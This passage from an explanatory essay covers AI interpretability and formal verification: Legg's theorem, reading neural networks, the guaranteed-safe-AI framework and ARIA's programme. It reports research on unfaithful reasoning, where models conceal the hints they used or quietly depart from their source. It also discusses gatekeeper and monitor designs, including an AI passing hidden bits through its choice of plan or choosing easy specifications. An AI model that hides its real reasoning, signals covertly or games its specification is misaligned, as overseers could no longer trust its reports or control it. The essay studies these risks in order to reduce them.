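Guessing at random doesn't help, because the program can always output the digit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability. The limit is nearly exact, since Legg showed that a predictor only slightly longer than n can learn every sequence of complexity up to n.

The theorem is weaker than it sounds in two ways. First, it applies only to predictors that can learn every sequence up to some complexity. A very short program can learn some sequences far more complex than itself. For instance, "always guess 0" eventually predicts any sequence that starts with a million random digits and continues with zeros.

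Second, the sequences that require a long predictor take an extremely long time to generate. Legg described a single short predictor that learns every sequence whose first n digits some program can produce in fewer than 2^n steps, for all large enough n. So the theorem doesn't rule out a short predictor for the sequences a real system might encounter. But Legg's predictor is far too slow to use. To guess the digit after the first 100, it runs every program up to 100 digits long for 2^101 steps each, about 6 × 10^60 steps in all. Speed is more likely to be the practical difficulty, because a program that has to answer quickly needs to store a lot that a slower one could work out each time.

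Legg also proved that, in any consistent formal system, there is a level of complexity beyond which nobody can prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to that level, although such predictors exist. If such proofs existed for every complexity level n, a short program could search through all proofs until it found one for a given n, then print the predictor. That program plus the number n would be a short description of a predictor that, by the first theorem, has no short description. For reasonable choices of formal system, Legg estimated that the limit is around n = 1,000, which is tiny. He concluded that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

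This limits what people can prove about how powerful a system is. It doesn't prevent them from proving that the same system never sends "open" when the pressure reading is above 100, because that proof doesn't require knowing what the system can learn.

In a 2025 exchange about the theorem, its critics mainly replied that a complex system can still be organised. Wikipedia is far too complex for anyone to hold in their head, but people use it easily because they can find the article they need and ignore the rest. A world model might be organised the same way, in modules that people could understand separately.

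The encyclopedia comparison is a good answer to the claim that the theorem alone makes powerful systems unreadable, but it is less reassuring about prediction. An overseer wants to know what a system will do, which may depend on thousands of entries at once, whereas someone consulting an encyclopedia wants one fact. Although Cyc's assertions were organised into microtheories, its staff still had to run it to find out where it would get stuck.

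### Matrices and their alternatives

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn argued in 2023, in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, that people were wrong to blame matrices for making AI hard to understand. Brains and artificial networks are the only general intelligences we know how to get. Both consist of huge numbers of simple connected units, and large matrices are probably the easiest systems of that kind to study. Biological neurons fire at different times, and researchers have to physically measure the strength of a connection between two of them. An artificial network calculates in a fixed order, and anyone with the file can copy it, read every number exactly and run it again.

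The second part of the argument was that networks are hard to read because of what they have learned. A model trained on nearly everything people have written has to represent whatever people write about, including things that never existed. 1a3orn predicted with high confidence that any other kind of model that predicted text as well as GPT-4 would also be very hard to interpret at first.

No other kind of model has predicted text that well, so nobody has tested the prediction. The subject matter plausibly sets a minimum level of complexity, but the form can add to it. ONCOCIN's developers, for example, found a table of rules much easier to read than the same rules one at a time. And if matrices are the most readable option anyone knows, all the known options may just be bad, which 1a3orn acknowledged would be very bad news for people pessimistic about interpretability.

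### Short programs that learn their way into noise

In *Glass box learners want to be black box* (May 2025), Cole Wyeth accepted that a short, elegant program for intelligence, with comments explaining every choice, was probably possible. But he expected it to learn and modify itself until it looked like noise.

One of Wyeth's reasons came from data compression. Suppose a greenhouse log records whether a valve was open on each of 3,000 days, and the valve opened every third day. The log takes 3,000 digits, but the rule takes one line. If a description contains a pattern, it can be shortened, so the shortest possible description has no patterns and looks random. Wyeth considered understanding a kind of compression, so he expected a mind with deep knowledge to look like white noise from outside.

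He also cited Legg's theorem. A language model's training algorithm is fairly simple, but the trained model that people use also contains what it absorbed from an enormous amount of text. Another reason was Manuel Blum's speedup theorem, which establishes that some problems have no fastest program, because for every program that solves one, another is much faster on all but finitely many inputs. A commenter explained that in one version of the proof, the faster programs save time by storing answers that the slower ones have to work out. If intelligence is like this, improving a program can mean adding unexplained facts to it indefinitely.

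Wyeth called his argument speculation, and its weakest part is the step from compression to noise. A system doesn't need the shortest possible description of what it knows. Its designers could accept one ten times as long if people could read it, as programmers already do when they use comments and meaningful names. But the designers would have to stop the learner from removing the extra material to save space or time, which a self-modifying system would have a reason to do.

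The essay's conclusion about safety doesn't depend on that step. Wyeth argued that a short starting program isn't safer for being short, because its designers still have to choose a safe objective and make sure the program actually optimises it. A trained language model may end up pursuing something other than its training score, and Wyeth suspected that the simplest learning programs would have the same problem. He still thought a deeper understanding of intelligence could lead to safer algorithms. One commenter said that understanding could, for example, rule out a particular kind of failure, but added that understanding an AI well often just means knowing how it will kill you.

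### Restricting how systems are built

If finished systems are so hard to read, people could instead limit how they build them. One respondent to Byrnes argued for this using a comparison with computer security. A programmer who writes software in a suitable formal language can often prove quite easily that it is secure, but proving even basic things about a downloaded program that nobody designed with proof in mind may be hopeless. The respondent therefore recommended looking for methods that only ever produce harmless ways of thinking, rather than training a network of 175 billion numbers and then trying to prove it safe. As an example of what makes proof hard, the respondent gave the Collatz process, which is simple enough to turn up by accident inside a messy program. A good construction method would never produce anything containing such a problem.

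Another commenter objected that mathematicians have proved a good deal about the Collatz process, and the original commenter accepted the correction. Byrnes offered better examples, noting that a programmer can easily write a program that certainly halts and has no deliberate backdoor, but may be unable to confirm either property in someone else's program.

The records of seL4 and CompCert support the general rule, since their developers wrote the code and the proofs to fit each other. No one yet knows whether any method restricted in this way can produce general intelligence. A programmer who had worked with veterans of the 1980s expert systems doubted it. In the 1990s, researchers in language processing and computer vision found that methods based on large arrays of numbers beat their collections of rules. The programmer thought this was because images and sound arrive as long lists of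 numbers, the system has to weigh many pieces of evidence, and the best answer is usually a set of probabilities. In the programmer's view, any system that handles such tasks well ends up looking like a matrix.

Someone replied that if systems built on numbers will probably kill everyone and systems built on logic probably won't, people should agree to use logic even though it works worse. That would be sensible if the logical system worked well enough to be useful and everyone kept to the agreement. The programmer saw no sign that a logical system would work well enough, even after decades of further work, and so favoured a permanent worldwide halt.

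### The size of office software

In *Corrigibility and the Frontiers of AI Alignment* (March 2026), Zack M. Davis regretted that the state of the art in alignment was to write a document in ordinary language describing what an AI's personality should be like. In an earlier part of the series, he had said he would have preferred engineers who understood every part of the human brain and could write code that did the same work "in pure form". The first comment below the post was a long transcript of someone explaining why such code probably cannot exist.

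The commenter started from a talk in which the computer scientist Alan Kay estimated that Microsoft Windows and Office together contained about 400 million lines of code. Kay blamed bad engineering. The commenter used to agree but had come to think that the code was long because of what users wanted. The typesetting program TeX does much of what Microsoft Word does in perhaps a thousandth of the code, but its users have to learn its rules. Word lets people put almost anything anywhere, so its programmers had to handle all the combinations. A general AI has to cope with the world as it is, so the commenter expected it to be at least as untidy.

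The commenter also noted that 400 million is about the number of parameters in a small version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and doubted that this was a coincidence. It probably is, because lines of code and parameters are very different, GPT-2 can't do the work of Office, and later models have hundreds of times as many parameters.

A reply used the same example to reach the opposite conclusion. People were able to write Word because it relies on a modest number of simple ideas that recur throughout the program, and most of its messy details matter in only one place each. A programmer who knows the main ideas can change one part without understanding the rest. Nobody can do this with an arbitrary part of a language model, and nobody could have written GPT-3 by hand. So very large systems can stay readable enough to maintain if people design them that way, though users still find bugs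 in Word and nobody has proved it free of them.

The commenter's other argument is harder to answer. A robot asked to fetch a jug of milk from downstairs can't use rules about stairs and fridges until it has turned the numbers from its camera into statements such as "the jug is on the top shelf". Nobody has managed to write rules that do this reliably in an ordinary house. A logic-based AGI would therefore probably need a learned component for perception, and people could read the AGI's reasoning but not how that component produced the statements the reasoning started from.

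### Learning a model that people can read

Some researchers have tried to build learning systems that produce readable knowledge. The person who made the Wikipedia comparison planned to do this for a whole world model, which would be written in a symbolic language, organised from the top down, and powerful enough to help solve AI safety. Reading it would be like learning a vast codebase and a new physics textbook together, which is hard but something people know how to do. One critic accepted that the model might be well organised but doubted that anything could be both that powerful and that easy to read.

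DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, is a smaller system of this kind. It solves problems by writing short programs, then adds the pieces its solutions share to a library that later programs can use. Starting with a few basic list operations, it built a function for finding the largest number, then one for finding the nth largest, and used them to sort a list. Each function in the library consists of simpler ones, as the Wikipedia argument calls for. But DreamCoder doesn't name its functions, so a person has to recognise what each one does, as with AM's "concept-421".

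Language models have made this approach more practical, because they can write code with sensible names. In 2025 a group that included Ellis introduced PoE-World, which models a video game with many small programs written by a language model. Each program predicts one aspect of what happens next, and the system learns how much weight to give each one. PoE-World built working models of Pong and parts of Montezuma's Revenge from short demonstrations. A person can read any one of the programs, but the prediction comes from their weighted combination, so the reader has to think about many rules at once, as with MYCIN's certainty factors. The system also received a list of the objects on the screen and their positions, rather than the raw picture, so it did not have to identify the objects itself.

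These projects are evidence that learned knowledge can be symbolic and fairly readable in small worlds, but they don't yet show whether it would stay that way in a large one.

### How much of a neural network people can read

Researchers have also made progress in reading neural networks, which are less opaque than their reputation suggests. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), researchers at Anthropic trained a second network to break down the activity inside Claude 3 Sonnet into as many as 34 million "features", patterns that often match something people have a word for. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures. When the researchers forced it to a high value, the model began to claim that it was the bridge. This partly answers Wentworth's challenge, because the researchers checked what the feature responded to and what it caused, rather than relying on its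 label.

The list of features was far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

In 2025 another Anthropic team traced the steps between question and answer in a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one group of features computed the approximate size of the sum and another computed its last digit, 5. Together these gave 95. The method produced a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and understanding the result for a prompt of a few dozen words could take a person hours.

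Researchers have also found some tidy structures. Several language models represent the days of the week as points arranged in a circle, which suits a sequence that repeats. A commenter in the 2026 discussion cited this result and said the field had a few clean mathematical models of individual phenomena but nothing like a unified theory, which seems about right. The two Claude models were also much weaker than those of late 2026, so these figures don't measure how much of a current model people can read.

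### Whether written reasoning can be trusted

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which offers another source of explanations. Unlike MYCIN's trace explanations, this reasoning is more text produced by the same network, and it may not match the calculation that determines the answer. When the team at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, the model described the method taught in schools of adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1.

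Unlike that after-the-fact explanation, the reasoning tested in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) was written before the answer. Suppose a model takes three steps to work out how many seedlings are left: 3 trays of 12 make 36, 5 die, and 31 remain. The researchers removed one step at a time and counted a step as necessary if the answer changed. They also presented each step alone and counted it as sufficient if it was enough to recover the answer. If the model really reasons through a chain of steps, most steps should be necessary and few should be sufficient.

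Most of the 16 models failed this test on judging the sentiment of a text and on school mathematics. The researchers called their reasoning "decorative", because the answer hardly depended on it. Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason did better, though not always:

| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o4-mini, on five of six tasks | 74% to 88% of steps necessary, at most 2% sufficient alone |
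| OpenAI's o4-mini, on medical questions | 24% of steps necessary |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on school mathematics | 54% of steps necessary |

xAI's Grok-4 did worse on sentiment with its reasoning mode switched on than with it off.

Decorative reasoning isn't always a bad sign. A person can tell at a glance that a film review is hostile, and any steps they wrote down would be decorative too. A high score shows only that the answer depends on the written steps, which may still omit something else that influenced it. Researchers at Anthropic tested for such omissions in 2025 by slipping hints about the answer into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to follow a hint, it mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time, compared with 39% for DeepSeek's R1.

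*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested models that had to stick to a source document even when they might object to its content, and sorted their written reasoning by how it led to the answer. DeepSeek-V3 reasoned faithfully in 81.3% of cases. GPT-4o's most common failure was to discuss the document's structure and then depart from the document without saying so. A Claude Sonnet model argued that the source was misinformation and then gave an answer that didn't follow it in 65.1% of all cases and 96.7% of cases on sensitive social topics.

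Someone reading only GPT-4o's reasoning would miss the departure. Claude's reasoning contains a sensible-looking argument about misinformation, and a reader would need to see the original instruction to know that the model had replaced its task with another one. The written reasoning would have been actively misleading if a model had reasoned towards following the source and then not followed it, but the researchers found almost no such cases.

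## From proofs about code to guarantees about the world, 2023 to 2026

If people cannot read how a general AI arrives at its plans, they may still be able to check each plan before anyone carries it out. In 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who had described the dangerous chess robot 15 years earlier, proposed requiring the AI to supply a mathematical proof with every plan. A small gatekeeper program would block any plan without a valid proof. Tegmark and Omohundro also wanted proofs about physical machines, for example that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens or that an AI chip will stop working after a set time.

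In 2006, Bringsjord and colleagues proposed robots that act only on a proof, but the robots had to reason in logic. In the newer proposal, the AI can be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as it can produce the proof.

### The three parts of a guarantee

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a general framework for proposals of this kind. It has three parts:

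- The **world model** describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its environment.
- The **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- The **verifier** produces a certificate, which other people can check, that the AI meets the specification in the world model.

The certificate may prove that a violation is impossible, or it may limit its probability. If M is the world model, P the AI's policy and S the specification, the limit has this form:

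Pr(P violates S, according to M) ≤ e

Within model M, policy P violates specification S with probability at most e. This is close to the theorem Russell and Tegmark described in 2016, in which assumptions about the environment imply requirements on behaviour.

The world model does the same job as the premises about the gas tank's sensor and valve. Without those premises, a proof about the controller's code could not establish that the tank wouldn't burst.

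The builders of logic-based AI wanted an explicit description of the world and an explicit statement of what the system must not do. The framework therefore brings back both, but not readable reasoning. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a guarantee can hold even if the AI remains uninterpretable, but they want people to be able to audit the world model. This model can be much smaller than Cyc because it needs only enough detail for the specification.

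Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide. A trained simulator that nobody can read comes near the bottom. Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited rank higher, as do models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics. Engineers already write adequate models by hand for aircraft controllers. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could do the same for the world economy or for an AI's human users. They suggest that language models might write these world models as programs, much as PoE-World does for video games.

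They argue that this work is needed because testing is not enough. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day of release. They also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. The bridges are a good argument for theory, though bridge engineers also rely on generous safety margins and materials tests.

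### One in a million or one in a hundred

Suppose the tank's inlet pipe has two shut-off valves, either of which can stop the gas, and each valve jams in one emergency out of 1,000. If the valves fail independently, both jam in one emergency out of a million. If the controller orders both valves to close in time, the verifier can prove that the probability of the tank bursting in an emergency is at most one in a million.

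The assumption that the valves fail independently is part of the world model. Suppose there is a 1% chance that it is false, perhaps because both valves contain a grease that stiffens in the cold. In that case the proof gives no limit at all, and the worst possibility is that the tank is certain to burst. The overall chance of a burst is then at most

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01

So a proof with a one-in-a-million limit provides only about 99% assurance. Improving the proof barely changes this, but improving the model does:

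| Limit proved within the model | Chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters | Highest overall chance of a burst |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1% | 1.0001% |
| 1 in a billion | 1% | 1.0000001% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 0.1001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The last row has by far the weakest proof, but it gives five times as much protection as the second row.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar calculation for a model that might go wrong at any time. If the chance of an error is at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With a chance of 1 in 10,000 per hour, that lower bound is 99.8% for a day but only 42% for a year. Small risks add up, as in Yudkowsky's argument about a billion rewrites. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest running a system for a limited period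 and then verifying it again or shutting it down. Verifying it again helps only if somebody also compares the model with what has happened in the meantime, because repeating the proof from the same mistaken model would not reduce the risk.

Nobody can prove the 1% figure either. It is an estimate of what the designers may have overlooked, and the designers of the radar in Greenland are unlikely to have included the moon in theirs. In *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics*, Omohundro (2024) asked members of a mailing list what puzzled them. Jobst Heitzig replied that every model is wrong to some extent, so it was unclear what a guarantee about a model guaranteed. He also doubted that probabilities were suitable for human behaviour or for unique events such as a global catastrophe, and preferred to plan for the worst case.

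### Mars landers and DNA synthesisers

No drone comes with a proof that it won't crash, and no DNA synthesiser comes with a proof that it can't make smallpox. Such proofs would be worth a lot of money whether or not AI was dangerous, so Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that somebody would already have produced some if they were remotely practical. He compared them with what engineers proved about the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. The engineers verified that its software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributed roughly 20% of the total risk to software, so even flawless software would leave about 80% of the risk.

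Dickson thought the most serious AI threats were also the hardest to model. He argued that scientists would have to simulate a whole human body, with its 36 trillion cells, over several years to predict precisely what a new virus would do to people. A leading simulation in 2022 covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. Scientists would also have to measure the body's starting condition, and when researchers at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the data filled 1.4 petabytes. Misinformation might be harder still to model, because even a true statement can mislead people out of context, and nobody knows in advance where a chatbot's answer will end up.

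Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, was just as doubtful about DNA in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He estimated that a machine that could prove its DNA was safe for humans would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He also objected that the three-part framework as a whole doesn't solve the problem, because its supporters still have to convince people that the world model matches the world. He would rather they spent the time listing the threats and asking directly why each one would or wouldn't be a problem.

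The example of the two valves supports his view of where the difficulty lies. But moving a problem can help if it becomes easier to inspect. A sceptic who reads that the model treats the valves as independent can ask about the grease, whereas nobody would find that assumption by reading a neural network's parameters. Dalrymple and colleagues defend the framework similarly, arguing that every plan for safe AI depends on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit.

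They also argue that an AI that can carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so a sufficiently accurate model must be possible. This is less convincing, because the AI's model might predict well and still be unreadable. A planner also needs to find only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover everything that might go wrong.

The dispute about DNA was partly a misunderstanding. Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark wanted a biosafety board to list the permitted sequences and the synthesiser to provably refuse anything else. They had never wanted a machine to work out which sequences were safe. Proving that the synthesiser obeys the list doesn't require simulating a human body, but the guarantee does require hardware that nobody can tamper with. The board would still have to do the difficult biology of deciding which sequences are safe, without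 a proof.

### Models that are cautious on purpose

Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, answered the critics in early 2025. She argued that a model can be inexact as long as it never excludes something that could really happen. A forecast that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be completely reliable without predicting the exact temperature. For viruses, she suggested checking whether any of their proteins could help them enter a human cell. If none of a virus's proteins could, it would not infect people, and nobody would need to simulate the rest of the body. She accepted that the check would also reject some useful gene therapies, and that protecting people this way was beyond current capabilities.

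Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modeling people by the set of things they might do and requiring the specification to hold for every one of them. If designers are too cautious and include every possible action, the model becomes useless. No journey in a self-driving car would be provably safe, for example, because another driver could always swerve into the car. Designers can instead assume that drivers mostly stay in their lanes, which makes a proof possible, but the proof doesn't cover a driver who swerves.

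Engineers can often manage with a modest model if they verify only that there is still time to stop. Suppose an unreadable neural network now controls how fast the gas tank fills, and a simple backup controller can take over and close the valve. As before, the sensor may be wrong by 5 bar, the pressure rises by at most 10 bar a second, and the valve takes 2 seconds to shut. The tank bursts at 150 bar. If the reading is below 110, the true pressure is below 115. It will still be below 125 after another second under the network's control, and below 145 by the time the backup has shut the valve. A gatekeeper can therefore let the network continue for another second whenever the reading is below 110, and hand over to the backup otherwise.

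This proof holds for any network, even one trained to burst the tank. It depends on the premises about the equipment being true and on having a safe way to stop. Many things a general AI might do have no equivalent of closing the valve. Once it has sent someone a persuasive message or published a dangerous design, no backup controller can undo that.

Even a provably safe plan could contain a hidden message. An AI that can choose among 1,000 safe plans can convey about 10 bits through its choice, perhaps to another AI. Ammann proposed requiring a second proof that the plan is the only correct one, so that the AI can only supply it or decline, which conveys at most one bit. That might work for a mathematical problem, but most practical tasks have many good solutions.

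Ammann also wanted a monitor that would compare the world model's predictions with what happened and switch to a backup if they diverged. A critic who had attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted the framework replied that monitoring would be entirely pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. But monitoring would be very useful in the example of the two valves, because it could reveal that both were getting slower in the cold. Monitoring addresses the 1% that the proof leaves out, though the critic was right that the word "guarantee" can hide how large that remainder is.

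### Writing down harm

Even with a perfect world model, someone would have to decide what to forbid. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and in what circumstances, and people disagree about borderline cases. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful. Fisher and his colleagues checked their agents against this kind of rule, but those agents stored each belief as a statement that the model checker could read, and nobody has a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network.

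Designers could also substitute something measurable, such as the number of reported injuries, but a capable planner could game that number like any other incomplete goal. The framework reduces the incentive to do so by requiring specifications that a system can satisfy completely. An agent that has to keep the pressure below 150 gains nothing by keeping it at 20, whereas an agent that maximises a utility function may always have a little more to gain.

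In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young (2025) uses information theory to argue that any specification of an external, ambiguous concept such as harm must be incomplete. Young also describes a proof that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete. NP-completeness doesn't rule out methods that are fast in most cases people care about, as with the calculations in Bayesian networks.

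The argument about incompleteness is harder to answer with a better verifier, but designers can avoid it by forbidding more than necessary. For example, the list of permitted DNA sequences excludes many harmless ones, but the synthesiser can follow it without a definition of harm.

Young proposes relying on limits that physical equipment enforces regardless of what the software does. On the gas tank, this could be a mechanical relief valve that opens at 120 bar even if the sensor is stuck and the controller has a bug. Physical limits suit pressure, speed and electrical power. They could also cut an AI off from a network, but they can't block bad advice while letting good advice through.

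Ammann accepted much of this. She recommended the approach for areas such as power grids and supply chains, where people have a solid scientific understanding of the system, but did not think it suited chatbots, because natural language was too open-ended. She hoped that many narrow guarantees would together cover a wide range of uses. Hatfield-Dodds doubted that people would be content with narrow systems. He expected machine learning to outperform explicitly written software at some tasks, and said that anyone could turn a planning tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and having a robot carry it out.

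### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

In 2024 language models could reliably verify only simple programs, such as those with a single loop. But in *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to make formal verification mainstream. He thought writing proofs was an ideal task for a language model, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again.

Progress over the following year was very fast. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which Claude produced in 11 days, mostly by itself. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

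In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by running small test programs on huge numbers of unusual inputs. For a library that opens images, a test might try millions of damaged files. Claude's proofs cover every possible input up to a fixed size. No amount of testing could do this, since there are more than 2^500,000,000 different files smaller than 64 megabytes.

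EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the conditions. Each theorem concerns one of 239 places where a test program calls a library, an input of less than 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Under those conditions the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers have written into the code). For an imaginary image library, the coverage would look like this:

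| Question | Does the proof settle it? |
|---|---|
| Can a damaged 10-megabyte file crash the function under test? | Yes, it cannot |
| Can a 100-megabyte file crash it? | No |
| Can a function that the test never calls crash? | No |
| Is the version for an ordinary Intel laptop safe? | No, that is a different compiled program |
| Does the picture on the screen match the file? | No |

The first row is valuable because attackers often use memory errors to take control of a computer. Claude also found bugs along the way that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs are about compiled code, so a compiler bug can't invalidate them, but they still depend on the models of the processor and Linux. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a similar proof for a complete program on x86, which is harder to model than RISC-V and is the type of processor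 in most laptops and servers.

Nobody is likely to read the proofs. They are 180 million lines long according to the title of Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, and a billion according to Keles (2026) in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. Keles is optimistic about verification but takes little confidence from the label "formally verified", because people use it for many different things and verified systems can still have bugs.

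The last row of the table concerns what Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls logic bugs, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should behave. Such bugs rarely cause a failure that an automated tool would notice. The researchers tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest methods worked best. To prove that a program has no logic bugs, somebody would first have to write those rules down.

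The software that checks the proofs can also go wrong. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) presents a short, nonsensical proof that Lean marked as correct. The bug was in how Lean extracts a piece of text, not in its kernel, the small core that checks each step. Kleppmann had good reason to trust a small checker, but people also rely on the much larger program around it.

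### Why ARIA changed its programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, in 2024 to put the framework into practice, with Dalrymple as director. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams were to develop methods for giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. ARIA hoped to show that advanced AI could do useful work in critical industries under such guarantees, and so build agreement that people should use powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

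In November 2025, Dalrymple cancelled the part of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme that would have trained specialised AI systems. ARIA moved the £18 million it had reserved for that work to tools for modelling and proof. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and that he now thought ordinary models would soon have most of the abilities he needed.

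The programme then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and to the lower likelihood of a timely international agreement on gatekeepers. Without counting on such an agreement, the programme would try to make society more resilient. Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple remains as an adviser. As of December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million between them, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The earlier projects on physical systems will run to their scheduled end, and the whole programme finishes at the end of 2027.

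ARIA changed course because AI was advancing quickly, and power grids and clinical trials remain among the programme's possible later applications, so these decisions don't show that guarantees about the physical world are impossible. But the programme has moved to the area where world models are easiest to write. A processor follows a published manual, which makes it easier to model than a patient. Nobody has yet produced a guarantee of this kind for everything a general AI might do.

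### What people still have to read

It has become much easier to prove that P meets S within M, which removes some old obstacles. An AI might redo a proof about a program like XCON every night, however often the program's rules changed, and engineers can attempt systems that would once have taken decades to verify.

Whether S is the right specification and whether M matches the world are separate questions. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss a case in which Claude Opus 5.5 translated part of Anthropic's software into formal languages and, after a couple of short prompts, produced 16 sets of corrections. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it doesn't settle whether the code is correct. They write that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions.

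AI can help with that part too, by looking for cases a specification has missed or suggesting that the grease in two valves might stiffen on the same cold night. But an AI that writes both the specification and the proof could choose a specification that is easy to satisfy, such as one the tank's controller meets by always sending "close".

Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as AI produces more of the proofs, and part of ARIA's programme aims to help people audit them. This requires far less reading than the task that defeated the builders of large knowledge bases, if the same specification can be reused many times. The 123 libraries could share one because "this program exits normally" means much the same for each of them. An AGI that scheduled a hospital's operations one day and designed a chemical plant the next would need a different specification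 and world model for each job, and people would have to understand both before they could rely on the proof.
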